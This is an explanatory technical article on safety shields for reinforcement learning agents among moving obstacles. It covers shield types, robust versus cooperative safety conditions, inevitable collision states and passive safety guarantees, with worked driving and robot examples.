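# Safe reinforcement learning among moving obstacles the agent cannot control

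## What does a safety shield do?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and comes to prefer those that earn more. Programs have learned Go, chess and drone racing this way, and researchers now apply the method to cars, robots and ships. On a public road, some of the agent's errors would cause collisions. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to train and run agents without harm. One of its tools is the shield, a component that lets only actions verified as safe reach the vehicle or robot, both during training and in use. Shields are hardest to build when the obstacles move and the agent cannot control them.

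Consider a car that follows another car along a single lane. The car that learns is the ego agent. The car ahead is a dynamic obstacle, which means anything that moves and that the ego agent must not hit. At each time step the ego agent observes a state (its own speed, the other car's speed, the gap between them), chooses an action (an acceleration) and receives a reward, say one point for every ten metres of progress. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, π. The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process, written (S, A, T, r, γ). S and A are the sets of states and actions, T gives the probability of each next state once the present state and action are fixed, r is the reward, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Learning is the search for the policy

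π* = arg max over π of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where E is the expectation, the average over everything that chance may bring.

The policy starts out more or less random, and the agent must explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet foresee. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, notes that exploration conflicts with any safety guarantee, which is why most training for vehicles still takes place in simulation. The model also treats other drivers as part of the transition function T, which determines how the present state and the agent's action lead to the next state. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, doubted that this works. A car's own motion fits the model well, but the next state also depends on drivers, cyclists and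 pedestrians, whose behaviour need not follow from the present state.

### Why penalties and cost limits let collisions through

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed why subtracting reward for a collision is a weaker safeguard than it looks. If an ordinary overtaking manoeuvre earns between −1 and 1, and an accident earns −r and happens with probability p, accidents lower the expected reward by only about pr. With p at one in a million and a penalty of 1,000, that is a thousandth of a point, which a slightly smoother overtake can offset. The penalty must therefore be far larger than 1/p. But the variance of the reward grows with pr², so a penalty of ten million would raise it to about a hundred million and make the estimates from which the agent learns extremely noisy. The argument is old and theoretical, but Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, describe the same problem in current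 methods, where small penalties tend to give unsafe policies and large ones give policies that hardly attempt the task.

A more disciplined approach is to keep safety out of the reward and define a separate cost for undesirable events. The designer then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays below a budget d. Because the limit applies only to the expected cost, individual episodes can still far exceed it. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten incurs four times the budget. They also tested five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks, and the worst tenth of episodes averaged 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Eight of the nine combinations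 of algorithm and task missed the average limit as well, so their high costs can't be attributed only to limiting the average. The ninth met the limit with an average of 19, but its worst tenth of episodes still averaged 139.

If the limit on expected cost is set to zero, meeting it means that violations have probability zero, since costs are never negative. Wagner and colleagues adopt this target, but their proof of convergence to zero cost covers only an idealised version of their algorithm in a finite model, and they assume that training happens where violations do no damage. The popular Lagrangian methods, which adjust the weight on cost during training, can violate the limit while that weight is still adapting, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Some methods, including the one in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), respect a cost limit throughout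 learning with high probability, but that limit applies to expected cost, not to each individual run.

### Where the shield sits

A shield checks single actions instead of averages. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys 47 works of this kind and puts them into one framework, based on a function φ(s, a) that returns 1 if the shield can verify action a as safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. Verification typically involves computing every state to which the action could lead and checking that each one meets the safety requirement and has at least one verified action available. Safety then follows by induction, because an ego agent that starts in a verified state and takes only verified actions always has another verified action available.

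The function may reject a safe action, but it must never accept an unsafe one. The progress lost through needless rejections is called conservatism, and it is a persistent drawback of the method.

A shield can be placed before the agent, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the agent, where it checks the chosen action and changes it if necessary before it reaches the vehicle. Control engineers call much the same device a safety filter. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) divide it into a fallback policy that keeps the system safe, a monitor that evaluates each proposed action, and an intervention scheme that overrides unsafe ones.

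### One command, three corrections

In a hypothetical example of the shield at work, the two cars both travel at 20 m/s, 25 m apart. The ego agent picks a new acceleration once a second, and each car can brake at up to 8 m/s². The ego agent must always be able to stop behind the car ahead, even if that car begins an emergency stop immediately.

The policy proposes an acceleration of +2 m/s². In the next second the ego agent would cover 21 m and reach 22 m/s, and it would then need another 22²/16 = 30.25 m to stop. The car ahead stops within 20²/16 = 25 m. The manoeuvre therefore needs a gap of 21 + 30.25 − 25 = 26.25 m, which is 1.25 m more than the available gap, so the command fails the check. What happens next depends on the type of shield.

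- **Action masking.** Let the menu of accelerations be −8, −2, 0 and +2. The shield strikes out +2 before the agent chooses. In practice it sets the probability of that action to zero and scales up the others until they sum to one.
- **Action replacement.** The agent proposes +2, and the shield substitutes a safe action that need not resemble it. This can be full braking at −8, or a random draw from the safe actions.
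- **Action projection.** The shield looks for the safe action nearest to the proposal. Here that is about +1.6 m/s², so the car still speeds up, only a little less.

Researchers disagree about projection. Wang and colleagues favour it because its corrections are smooth, whereas switching abruptly to a fallback can make a vehicle jerk back and forth at the edge of the safe set. Krasowski and colleagues found that projected actions land on the boundary of what is safe, which tends to leave few safe actions at the next step, and that small numerical errors can leave the optimisation without a solution. They compared all three types of shield on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. No shielded agent violated the safety requirement, while unshielded agents continued to do so even after their learning had settled. Replacement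 gave the highest reward on average, and subtracting a small penalty whenever the shield intervened helped further. These experiments show that shielding works on balancing tasks with bounded disturbances, but they don't establish which type suits traffic because nothing else moves in them.

### What every shield needs

The braking calculation rested on four ingredients, and no shield can do without them.

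The safety requirement must be exact enough for a computer to check. Even a simple rule such as "never collide" must be defined carefully because, as Krasowski points out, a careless definition may mean that only trivial actions, such as standing still at a junction, can be verified as safe.

The model of the ego agent can be much simpler than the real vehicle, provided it is conformant, meaning it covers everything the real vehicle might do. In the example, the model was a single number for the brakes, which would be wrong on ice.

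The shield also needs a model of everything else, which is harder to build because engineers can measure their own car but do not know where other people will go. Even the short calculation above relied on the assumptions that the car ahead never brakes harder than 8 m/s² or reverses, that nobody cuts into the gap, and that nobody follows so closely that full braking causes a collision from behind. The shield must not overestimate the ego agent's brakes or underestimate those of the car ahead.

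Finally, the shield needs a fail-safe manoeuvre, a verified fallback for when no other action passes its check. On the road this is usually braking to a stop. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, gives landing as the equivalent for a drone. The manoeuvre has to be available from the outset, because a shield switched on when the car is already two metres behind a braking lorry cannot prove that any action is safe.

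All of this assumes that the ego agent's sensors report the state correctly within known error bounds. Krasowski and colleagues list this assumption among the limits of the approach, because even a correct proof cannot guarantee the safety of a pedestrian the camera missed.

### Soft, probabilistic and hard

The same survey classifies safe reinforcement learning methods by the strength of their safety guarantees. Penalties and cost limits are soft constraints, which encourage safe behaviour but do not prove that any particular action is safe. They need no model, so they are a sensible choice where a violation does little harm. A probabilistic guarantee is a proof that the safety requirement holds with at least a stated probability. Shields can also provide this, by allowing only actions whose risk stays below a threshold. A hard guarantee is a proof that the requirement always holds if the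 model's assumptions hold.

Krasowski illustrates the difference with a vehicle that must cross a moving obstacle's path to reach its goal. Under soft constraints, the two touch slightly. With a probabilistic guarantee, the vehicle avoids the obstacle within stated confidence bounds. With a hard guarantee, it slows down, lets the obstacle pass in front, and reaches the goal later than in the other two cases.

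### The original design

Shields began as add-ons for reactive systems, programs that respond continuously to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied them to learning agents, and Nathan Fulton and André Platzer independently developed a related method based on theorem proving. The design of Alshiekh and colleagues takes a safety requirement and an abstraction of the environment as inputs. The requirement is written in temporal logic, a formal language that uses terms such as "always" and "at the next step" to state what must hold over time. The abstraction is a coarse model with finitely many states that must allow for everything the real environment can do.

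An algorithm builds a game between two players from these. In every round, the environment picks what the agent observes next, and then the system picks an action. The system wins if the play never reaches an unsafe state. Before learning starts, the algorithm solves this game to find the winning region, the set of states from which the ego agent can stay safe forever, whatever the others do within the model. The shield allows exactly those actions that are certain to keep the play inside this region. It blocks an action only if the environment could force a violation afterwards.

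Their example of a hot-water tank shows how far ahead the shield looks. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. The agent controls only the inlet valve, which lets in 1 to 2 litres per second when open and must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Someone else draws off water at 0 to 1 litre per second. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, since three seconds of full inflow with no outflow could fill the tank to the brim. The algorithm derived the 93-litre limit itself from the game.

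In the experiments, a simulated car that learned to drive around a block without a shield was still hitting walls at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. In another test, a robot shared a small grid with an opponent that circled the centre. The computer constructed the shield in 0.6 seconds, and only the unshielded robots incurred penalties for violations. That opponent was easy to handle, however, because the shield had a precise model of the environment. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports a harder test, in which a delivery drone shares its grid with a second drone and the model lets the second drone try to collide with it. The shielded agent never violated the requirement, and it learned the delivery task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed.

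The shield has to stay in place after training, because a learner that has relied on corrections may still propose unsafe actions. The shield's proof of safety holds only in environments that match its abstract model. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues use to build the shield, the system wins if the environment does something the model excludes. If other cars stand still, keep a constant speed or do not exist in the model, the algorithm will return a shield with a valid proof, and the car can still crash. The fault then lies in the designer's model, since shielding has allowed for the environment as a second player from the start.

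## Why do shields fail when others move on their own?

The proof behind a shield covers only those moves of other road users that the model includes, and logic can state exactly where many models go wrong. Let s be the present state, a the ego agent's action, b whatever everyone else does during the same time step, and δ(s, a, b) the state that follows. Let X be a set of states that already count as safe. The ego agent can be sure of staying in X only if

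∃a ∀b: δ(s, a, b) ∈ X,

which means that there is an action that works for every move of the others. A shield that treats the environment as something the ego agent controls checks a much weaker condition:

∃a ∃b: δ(s, a, b) ∈ X.

Here one favourable combination of the agent's and the others' moves is enough to count as safe. Few designers choose this condition deliberately, but it arises when a planner searches over the movements of all vehicles at once and picks a joint plan in which nobody collides. More often, the model leaves out b, the others' moves. Its transition function takes only the state and the ego agent's action, so the designer has already reduced the others' behaviour to a single guess.

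If nothing else moves, b has only one possible value and the two conditions are equivalent. A faulty shield will therefore pass every test where the only obstacles are walls and parked cars.

### From one safe step to the winning region

One safe step is not enough, since it may lead into a dead end. To look further ahead, the algorithm needs an operator that takes a set of states X and returns the states from which the ego agent can enter X in one step. The two conditions give two such operators:

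Pre_robust(X) = { s : ∃a ∀b, δ(s, a, b) ∈ X }

Pre_coop(X) = { s : ∃a ∃b, δ(s, a, b) ∈ X }

Let F be the set of all collision-free states, and let any collision during a step count as a move out of F. The computation starts with F and repeatedly discards the states from which the ego agent can't be sure of staying in the current set:

W₀ = F,  W₍ₖ₊₁₎ = Wₖ ∩ Pre(Wₖ).

With finitely many states, the set must eventually stop changing. If Pre is the robust operator, the final set W is the winning region, since every state in W has an action that keeps the agent in W whatever the others do. From a discarded state, no policy can rule out a collision. *Shielded Analysis* (2026) uses the term "attractor shell" for the states discarded in a given round, and the round number gives their distance from a violation in optimal moves.

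The most permissive correct shield allows every action that keeps the ego agent in the winning region W for every obstacle move b. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) calls it "hopeless" to ensure safe behaviour from any state outside the winning region, so a shield has to keep the agent from ever leaving W.

Any state that passes the robust test also passes the cooperative one, so the cooperative computation always returns a set that contains the true winning region. The only error it can make is to accept unsafe actions.

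The order of the quantifiers matters too. Suppose a robot and a pedestrian reach a pair of narrow doors at the same moment. If the robot sees which door the pedestrian takes, it can always take the other one, so for every b there is a suitable a. If both must choose at once, neither door is guaranteed to be safe for the robot. *Shielded Analysis* describes learning methods for simultaneous games that let players randomise, but choosing a door at random would improve the robot's odds without guaranteeing its safety. A turn-based model can miss this problem by letting the ego agent move second. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues avoids the problem because it must approve an action before the next observation is known.

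### Five cells and nowhere to hide

A small hypothetical example shows how much the two answers can differ. A corridor has five cells in a row, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The ego agent and another robot occupy different cells, which gives 5 × 4 = 20 collision-free states. In each round, both robots simultaneously stay put or move to an adjacent cell. They collide if they end up in the same cell or swap cells.

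The cooperative computation classifies all 20 states as safe because both robots can stand still in any of them, so the algorithm never discards a state.

The robust computation begins with the same 20 states. Take the state in which the ego agent is in cell 1 and the other robot is in cell 2, written (1, 2). If the ego agent stays, the other robot can step onto it. If it moves right, it collides with a robot that stays put or comes the other way. The algorithm discards (1, 2), along with its mirror image at the other end of the corridor, and continues:

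| Round | Discarded states with the ego agent on the left | States left, after discarding mirror images too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 18 |
| 2 | (1, 3), (2, 3) | 14 |
| 3 | (1, 4), (2, 4), (3, 4) | 8 |
| 4 | (1, 5), (2, 5), (3, 5), (4, 5) | 0 |

The winning region is empty because the other robot can force a collision, even with a simple strategy. If it starts on the right and moves left without stopping, it will run into the ego agent within four rounds. Advance warning would not help the ego agent, because it can't get past.

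An empty winning region is the correct answer to the problem as posed, but a shield built from it permits no actions. The region can be nonempty only if we assume something about the other robot. Suppose a rule forbids it to enter cell 1. There are now 16 collision-free states. The algorithm discards one, then two, then three, and stops with 10 left. In all 10, the ego agent is between the other robot and cell 1, so it can stay safe forever by moving to cell 1 and waiting there. In the six discarded states, the other robot blocks the ego agent's way to cell 1.

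Roads have refuges of this kind, such as a lay-by or the space in front of a driver who must by law keep a safe distance. A shield that relies on a refuge has a hard guarantee only while other drivers follow the rule that makes the refuge safe. Without such a rule, a hard guarantee may be impossible.

### Braking for something that comes closer

The same error appears in ordinary stopping distances. Suppose the ego agent is a car driving at 20 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s². It stops in 2.5 seconds, after travelling 20²/16 = 25 m. Its sensors detect an object 40 m ahead in a lane too narrow to swerve in. A shield that models only the car's own motion classifies this state as safe, with 15 m to spare.

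Now let the object be a scooter that approaches at 10 m/s. The car brakes fully from the first moment. After t seconds the gap is

40 − (20t − 4t²) − 10t = 4t² − 30t + 40,

which reaches zero at t = (30 − √260)/8, or about 1.7 seconds. The car is then still moving at about 6 m/s, and the two meet at a combined speed of 16 m/s. Since the car could not have braked any harder, the collision was already unavoidable when the shield declared the state safe. Researchers call this an inevitable collision state.

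If the rider also brakes at 8 m/s², the scooter stops within 6.25 m. The two then need 31.25 m in total to stop, which is less than the 40 m available, so they don't collide. The cooperative condition accepts the state because this one safe outcome is possible.

A gap of more than 50 m doesn't fully solve the problem. The car will have stopped by the time the scooter arrives, but the scooter will still hit it unless the rider reacts. Whether that counts as a failure of the shield depends on what the shield was meant to guarantee.

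### How driving shields lose their guarantee

A table in Wang and Althoff's *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis* lists 29 learning methods for automated driving, with the guarantee each one provides and the way it predicts other traffic. Only four have a guarantee for unlimited time. All four use physical limits or traffic rules to work out what other vehicles could do, so their check covers a whole range of movements. Nine of the 29 make no explicit prediction. The table also shows the different ways that methods weaken "for every b".

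The crudest substitute is to assume that obstacles stay where they are. Two of the methods consider only static obstacles, although both were designed for highways. A racing method steers by an artificial potential field, an imaginary force that pushes the car away from obstacles, and calculates it from current positions alone. The scooter example illustrates this failure with numbers.

Other methods let the obstacles move, but only along a single predicted path. One highway method assumes constant speed when it calculates the safe distance. Suppose two cars travel at 20 m/s, 10 m apart. At constant speed, the gap stays at 10 m. If the car in front makes an emergency stop at 8 m/s² and the ego agent's next decision comes one second later, they collide after 1.75 seconds, even though the ego agent brakes as hard as it can. More sophisticated predictions have the same weakness. The table includes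 methods that predict the most likely behaviour or use a neural network to foresee collisions, but Wang and Althoff object that actual behaviour may differ substantially from any particular prediction. They do credit the method based on most likely behaviour with a probabilistic guarantee.

Even an explicit worst-case assumption can be too narrow. A common one is that every car ahead might brake at full force, which covers the worst that a car can do within its lane. Wang and Althoff compared this assumption with a prediction that covers all movements allowed by physics and traffic rules. Both were adequate over 0.4 seconds, but over one second the lane-based assumption missed a car that changed lanes. They then tested an earlier method built on that assumption by feeding it random actions, with planning horizons from 0.04 to 4 seconds. The share of runs in which the ego agent caused a collision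 or left the road rose with the horizon. A worst-case assumption must therefore cover everything the other vehicle can do. Checking only the extreme input is enough for braking, where it gives the extreme outcome, but not for steering.

Some shields rely on others to give way. One method for intersections assumes that braking is always safe, but a car that stops in the middle of a junction is safe only if the cross traffic also stops, so the table lists the method as having no guarantee. Another intersection method uses one central policy to drive all the vehicles. The cooperative condition is correct there because b is under the system's control. The table therefore lists a guarantee for the method's planning horizon, though it would no longer hold if a human driver entered the intersection.

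A shield can also fail because it checks too few steps ahead, even if it treats the others correctly. In the corridor, a worst-case check that covers only two rounds accepts 14 of the 20 states, and all 14 are lost. Six methods in the table guarantee safety only until the end of the planned manoeuvre or for a single time step. This error can occur even with a stationary obstacle, because a two-second plan can avoid a wall throughout and still end one metre from it at high speed. Wang and Althoff therefore make each plan end in an invariably safe set, from which the ego agent can avoid collisions indefinitely under the assumptions made about others.

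Finally, the shield may have no safe action left, either because someone broke an assumed rule or because the ego agent started in a bad position. Wang and Althoff built 2,816 test scenarios from recordings of German highway traffic and replaced one of the recorded cars with the ego agent. In 16.5% of the scenarios, their shield had no provably safe way to control speed and distance at the start. Some of those starting points may have been safe, since the method approximates the safe set with a smaller, simpler shape, but a shield in real traffic would still have to choose an action in all of them.

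The proof no longer covers what the shield does then. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a software library whose shields permit an action if its risk of an eventual violation stays below a threshold. If no action qualifies, the shield permits those with the lowest risk. This is sensible when the risks differ, but in the five-cell corridor every action in every state eventually leads to a collision against a worst-case opponent. All actions therefore tie at a risk of 1, and the shield would permit everything, including a step straight into the other robot. A rule based on eventual risk does not distinguish a crash now from a crash four rounds later, although on a road the extra seconds could give the other driver time to react.

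### Simulating a single future

Solving the game in advance takes a great deal of computation as the number of state variables grows, and every new arrangement of obstacles adds more variables. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, Bastani (2019) proposed checking only the current state while the robot is running. The method needs a backup policy, which for a car might be to brake hard, and a set of invariant states from which the backup policy keeps the robot safe forever. At each time step, the shield simulates the learned policy's proposed action followed by up to N steps of the backup policy. If the simulated robot reaches an invariant state without passing through an unsafe one, the real robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

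If the robot starts in an invariant state, the same induction used for other shields proves that it stays safe, because the backup policy can always rescue it. The check takes time proportional to N, and the learned policy can be any neural network.

All this depends on Bastani's stated assumptions that the dynamics are known and deterministic, that the robot perceives obstacles accurately, and that there are safe equilibria, states in which the robot can remain at rest. Bastani's examples of obstacles are walls, buildings and trees. Under these conditions, a single simulation is as good as a proof, because only one future can follow from a given sequence of actions. But if a car in the next lane can either brake or change lanes, the simulation checks only one of these possibilities.

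The equilibrium is also a problem. It is a state x with an action u such that x = f(x, u), where f gives the next state. If x includes the positions of other vehicles, the equation can hold only when they are also at rest. A car stopped in moving traffic is therefore not in equilibrium, and the induction has no state to end in.

Later versions relax some of these assumptions, but rarely the one about other people. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues tried to keep the original shield from halting the robot in front of every obstacle. When the learned action fails the check, their shield searches five steps ahead for a sequence of actions that makes progress and from which the backup policy can still bring the robot to safety at every step. They tested it on 13 simulated tasks, eight of them with moving obstacles.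 In the hardest, the goal lies behind two thick, rotating circular walls, each with a small opening. In one version of this task, the original shield intervened about 240 times per episode and the agent's return was −0.9. With the new shield, there were 24 interventions per episode and the return was 13.0. The search took 0.4 seconds per step on average, in unoptimised code.

These gains are large, but the obstacles only rotate or travel in small circles, all predictably, and the shield has an exact model of their motion. Banerjee and colleagues list the need for a deterministic model with perfect information among the limits of their method. Their results show that a shield can get an agent past obstacles whose motion is known without losing much progress, but they provide little evidence about how it would perform in traffic.

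Robot arms raise the same difficulty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* (2024) replaces the usual braking manoeuvre with a learned backup policy that dodges obstacles, and uses a simulated run of that policy to judge whether the next state is safe. According to the paper, this judgement is "non-trivial" because the obstacles' exact motion might not be known in advance and the arm's joints limit how quickly it can move away.

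*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) drops the requirement that the robot's dynamics be known. Its shield learns them from data, using a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty. At each step t, the shield lets the learned policy act only if the backup policy could bring the robot back with probability at least 1 − εₜ. If the εₜ add up to ε, the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. The method still assumes a backup policy with a known invariant set, and it treats obstacles as fixed forbidden regions.

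Other drivers do not fit the method's model of random disturbances, which assumes that each disturbance is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. A driver who has begun to change lanes will probably continue, and may be reacting to something the ego agent did.

### Obstacles that react and obstacles that don't

The rotating walls are non-reactive obstacles: their motion does not depend on what the ego agent does. A train on its track is another example, at least over the few seconds in which it can't brake noticeably. For such obstacles, the shield can compute the forbidden areas in advance. Wang and Althoff define Oₖ as the set of positions that any other road user could occupy at time step k. A plan avoids collisions if the ego agent's outline stays outside O₁ at step 1, O₂ at step 2 and so on. These areas change over time, but not when the ego agent changes its plan. With time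 as an extra dimension, a moving obstacle becomes a fixed shape, and the ego agent only has to find a path around it. The shield can compute this shape even if only limits on the obstacle's speed and acceleration are known, but the shape then gets wider at later time steps.

A reactive obstacle responds to the ego agent. When a car signals and edges towards the next lane, a driver in that lane may slow down to let it in or speed up to close the gap. The ego agent's plan therefore affects the prediction of what the other driver will do, and that prediction determines which plans are safe. This makes the problem a game, and its solution is a strategy that chooses each action in response to the other driver's moves.

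The forbidden-area method can still be sound in this case if Oₖ contains every position that the other driver could physically reach, because that includes every position the driver could reach in response to the ego agent. But the method is then conservative, for two reasons. The ego agent can't count on anyone to make room, and it must find one plan that avoids every possible movement, although in practice it would see what the other driver did and adjust. In dense traffic every gap could close, so there may be no provably safe moment to merge. It is never sound to replace a reactive driver with a single path calculated as if the ego agent were not there.

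In tests with recorded traffic, other cars can't respond to the agent because it was absent when the recording was made. When Wang and Althoff ran their highway scenarios with random actions, 11.5% ended in collisions that they attribute to other vehicles. Real drivers might have braked in some of those cases. Recorded drivers also never react to the agent in ways that make a situation more dangerous, so these tests can be too harsh in some respects and too lenient in others.

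Pranger and Könighofer used the game formulation for an experiment in MiniGrid, a popular set of small grid worlds for reinforcement learning. The agent has to reach a goal without being caught by a second figure, the adversary. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal, loses 1 if caught, and loses 0.01 for every step. The software translates the grid world automatically into a game in which the adversary may make any move available to it, and then computes

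max over the agent's policies of min over the adversary's policies of P(the agent is never caught).

This is the robust condition expressed in probabilities instead of yes or no. The experimenters set the permitted risk to zero and averaged the results over five training runs. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept clear of the adversary. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary. Its reward stayed low, and the number of times it was caught rose steadily throughout training. Pranger and Könighofer conclude that worst-case shielding helps learning because the agent can concentrate on the task instead of discovering evasion by trial and error.

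The adversary follows a fixed patrol route and does not react to the agent, but the shield guards against a pursuer that might do anything. The result shows that an agent under such a cautious shield could still finish the task on a small grid. It does not show how well the shield would work against an opponent that hunts the agent, or how much faster an agent would be if its shield took the route into account. The software also has to store every state of the game individually, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of moving objects. On a grid of 100 cells, six road users can be arranged in about a trillion ways.

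## What safety can be promised when others can cause a collision?

Another driver can hit a car waiting at a red light, and the waiting car may have no way to escape. A shield that had to guarantee no collision ever happens would therefore have to forbid waiting at the light, along with almost everything else a car does in traffic.

Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2012), in *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments*, explain why better planning cannot guarantee that a robot will avoid every collision. Suppose the robot knows only that a nearby object moves at no more than V metres per second. After t seconds, the object could be anywhere within Vt metres of where it started. This disc grows until it covers everywhere the robot can move, after which no position is provably collision-free. Avoiding every collision can be guaranteed only under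 generous assumptions, such as that the robot's top speed is a multiple of everyone else's. Researchers therefore prove weaker guarantees, which differ in the kind of collision they still permit.

### States with no way out

The car in the previous section that met a scooter 40 m ahead was in an inevitable collision state. Thierry Fraichard and Hajime Asama worked out this concept in *Inevitable collision states* (2004), and Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, gives the formal condition. A state s is an inevitable collision state if

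∀φ ∈ Φ ∃t: φ(s, t) is a collision.

Here Φ contains every sequence of controls the robot could apply from now on, with no time limit, and φ(s, t) is the state that a given sequence produces at time t. The definition assumes that the future motion of everything else is known. Meeting it is therefore a stricter condition than being outside the winning region, where the others can force a collision but might not.

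Fraichard calculates how much room a robot that can reverse needs when an object approaches at constant speed. If the robot moves at speed v, the object at speed v_b, and the robot's maximum acceleration is a, the robot needs (v + v_b)²/2a. The car moving at 20 m/s would need 900/16 = 56.25 m when the scooter approaches at 10 m/s, because the car must stop and then back away at 10 m/s for as long as the scooter keeps coming. This assumes that the road behind the car is clear and that the car can accelerate backwards as hard as it brakes.

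Fraichard also examined the collision-avoidance methods of several robots that had worked among the public, including museum guides and an automated wheelchair. Each method ignored the motion of other objects or accounted for it only a limited time ahead. The robots had nevertheless run without notable collisions. Fraichard conjectured that this was because visitors avoided the robots, and that a crowd of blind people would have fared worse.

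Inevitable collision states take a lot of computation to identify. A program must find a collision-free trajectory of unlimited length to show that a state is not one of them, and must rule out all such trajectories to show that it is. The number of states also grows exponentially with the number of variables, as it did in the grid games of the previous section. One car's state takes five numbers (two for position and one each for heading, speed and steering angle), so 100 possible values for each number give ten billion states. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff name this growth as the drawback of the approach.

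Approximations take less computation, but according to *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, most of them are either overly conservative or give no proper guarantee. Even an exact answer may be of little use in a crowd, where, as Althoff, Althoff and colleagues note in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, the set often grows so large that the robot has to stop and wait too often.

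### At rest when it happens

A more modest promise is that the ego agent will be standing still if a collision happens. Maček, Vasquez and colleagues (2009), in *Towards Safe Vehicle Navigation in Dynamic Urban Scenarios*, call this passive safety. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, write it as

v ≠ 0 → ‖p_r − p_o‖ > 0,

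where v is the robot's speed, and p_r and p_o are the positions of the robot and of any obstacle. In words, if the robot is moving, it is not touching anything.

A state is passively safe if at least one braking manoeuvre keeps the robot clear of everything until it is at rest. Passive safety is much easier to check than absolute safety because the calculation ends when the robot stops. Bouraine and colleagues also point out that if everything that moves stayed passively safe, there would be no collisions, since every collision involves at least one moving object.

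Passive safety can permit reckless behaviour. Maček and colleagues give the example of a robot that drives onto a railway track. The robot has time to stop before the train arrives, so the manoeuvre is passively safe, but the train may be unable to stop. Zhang and Fisac (2021), in *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception*, call passive safety a weak guarantee for the same reason. An emergency stop on a motorway can be passively safe even if the drivers behind have no way to avoid the stopped car.

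Bouraine and colleagues defend the weaker promise by arguing that a limited guarantee is better than none. That is a fair argument for a slow robot in a building, where a stationary machine is easy to avoid, but it is much less persuasive for a car in fast traffic.

### Leaving others room to stop

Passive friendly safety removes the railway problem. The robot must be passively safe, and when it comes to rest, every moving obstacle must also be farther away than

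V²/2b_o + τV,

where V is the obstacle's top speed, b_o the weakest braking it might have, and τ its longest reaction time. A train that travels at 30 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s² needs 450 m to stop, plus the distance it covers before the driver reacts. A robot that keeps this promise would have to stay off the track unless the train was at least that far away.

Unlike the cooperative condition in the previous section, passive friendly safety uses "there exists a move" correctly. The robot must be able to stop in time whatever the obstacle does, and the obstacle must then have some way to stop in time too. If the obstacle doesn't stop, the collision still happens, but the robot has met the condition.

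### Responsibility for what lies ahead

Both promises can be awkward for a robot with something close behind it. Strict passive safety would make it brake, although driving away would be better. Mitsch and colleagues therefore define passive orientation safety, which limits the robot's responsibility to its field of vision:

v ≠ 0 → ( ‖p_r − p_o‖ > 0 or (o was out of view and |β| < γ) ).

The robot drives along circular arcs. If it is moving when a collision happens, the collision is excusable only if the obstacle was out of view when the robot chose its present arc and the robot has stayed within the area visible at that moment. It stays within that area as long as the angle β it has travelled around the arc is smaller than γ, the width of its field of vision. The robot must also be able to stop before leaving the area, so on an arc of radius r its stopping distance must be shorter than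 γ|r|, with γ in radians. With a 180-degree view and a stopping distance of 1.31 m, the radius must be more than about 0.42 m.

This division of responsibility suits roads with lanes, where drivers behind can see where the car in front is going. But the condition restricts only the angle of view and assumes that the robot sees everything within that angle, at any distance. Bouraine and colleagues handle limited range and blocked views by treating every point on the edge of the visible area as an object that might move towards the robot at top speed.

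### What Mitsch and colleagues proved

Mitsch and colleagues proved all three promises with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems in which a program makes decisions at separate moments while physical motion continues in between. Their obstacles may move in any direction and change direction at will, but never exceed a known speed V. The robot drives forwards, brakes at b, accelerates at no more than A, and takes at most ε seconds between decisions. For passive safety, it may choose a new arc and accelerate only if the gap to every obstacle is greater than

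v²/2b + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V)).

Otherwise it brakes on its current path. Suppose the robot drives at 2 m/s, with b = 2 m/s², A = 1 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s. A person approaches at up to 1.5 m/s, may need a second to react, and then slows down at 1.5 m/s².

| Part of the gap | Formula | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Robot brakes | v²/2b | 1.00 m |
| Person approaches meanwhile | Vv/b | 1.50 m |
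| Robot accelerates until its next decision | (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V)) | 0.53 m |
| Person reacts | τV | 1.50 m |
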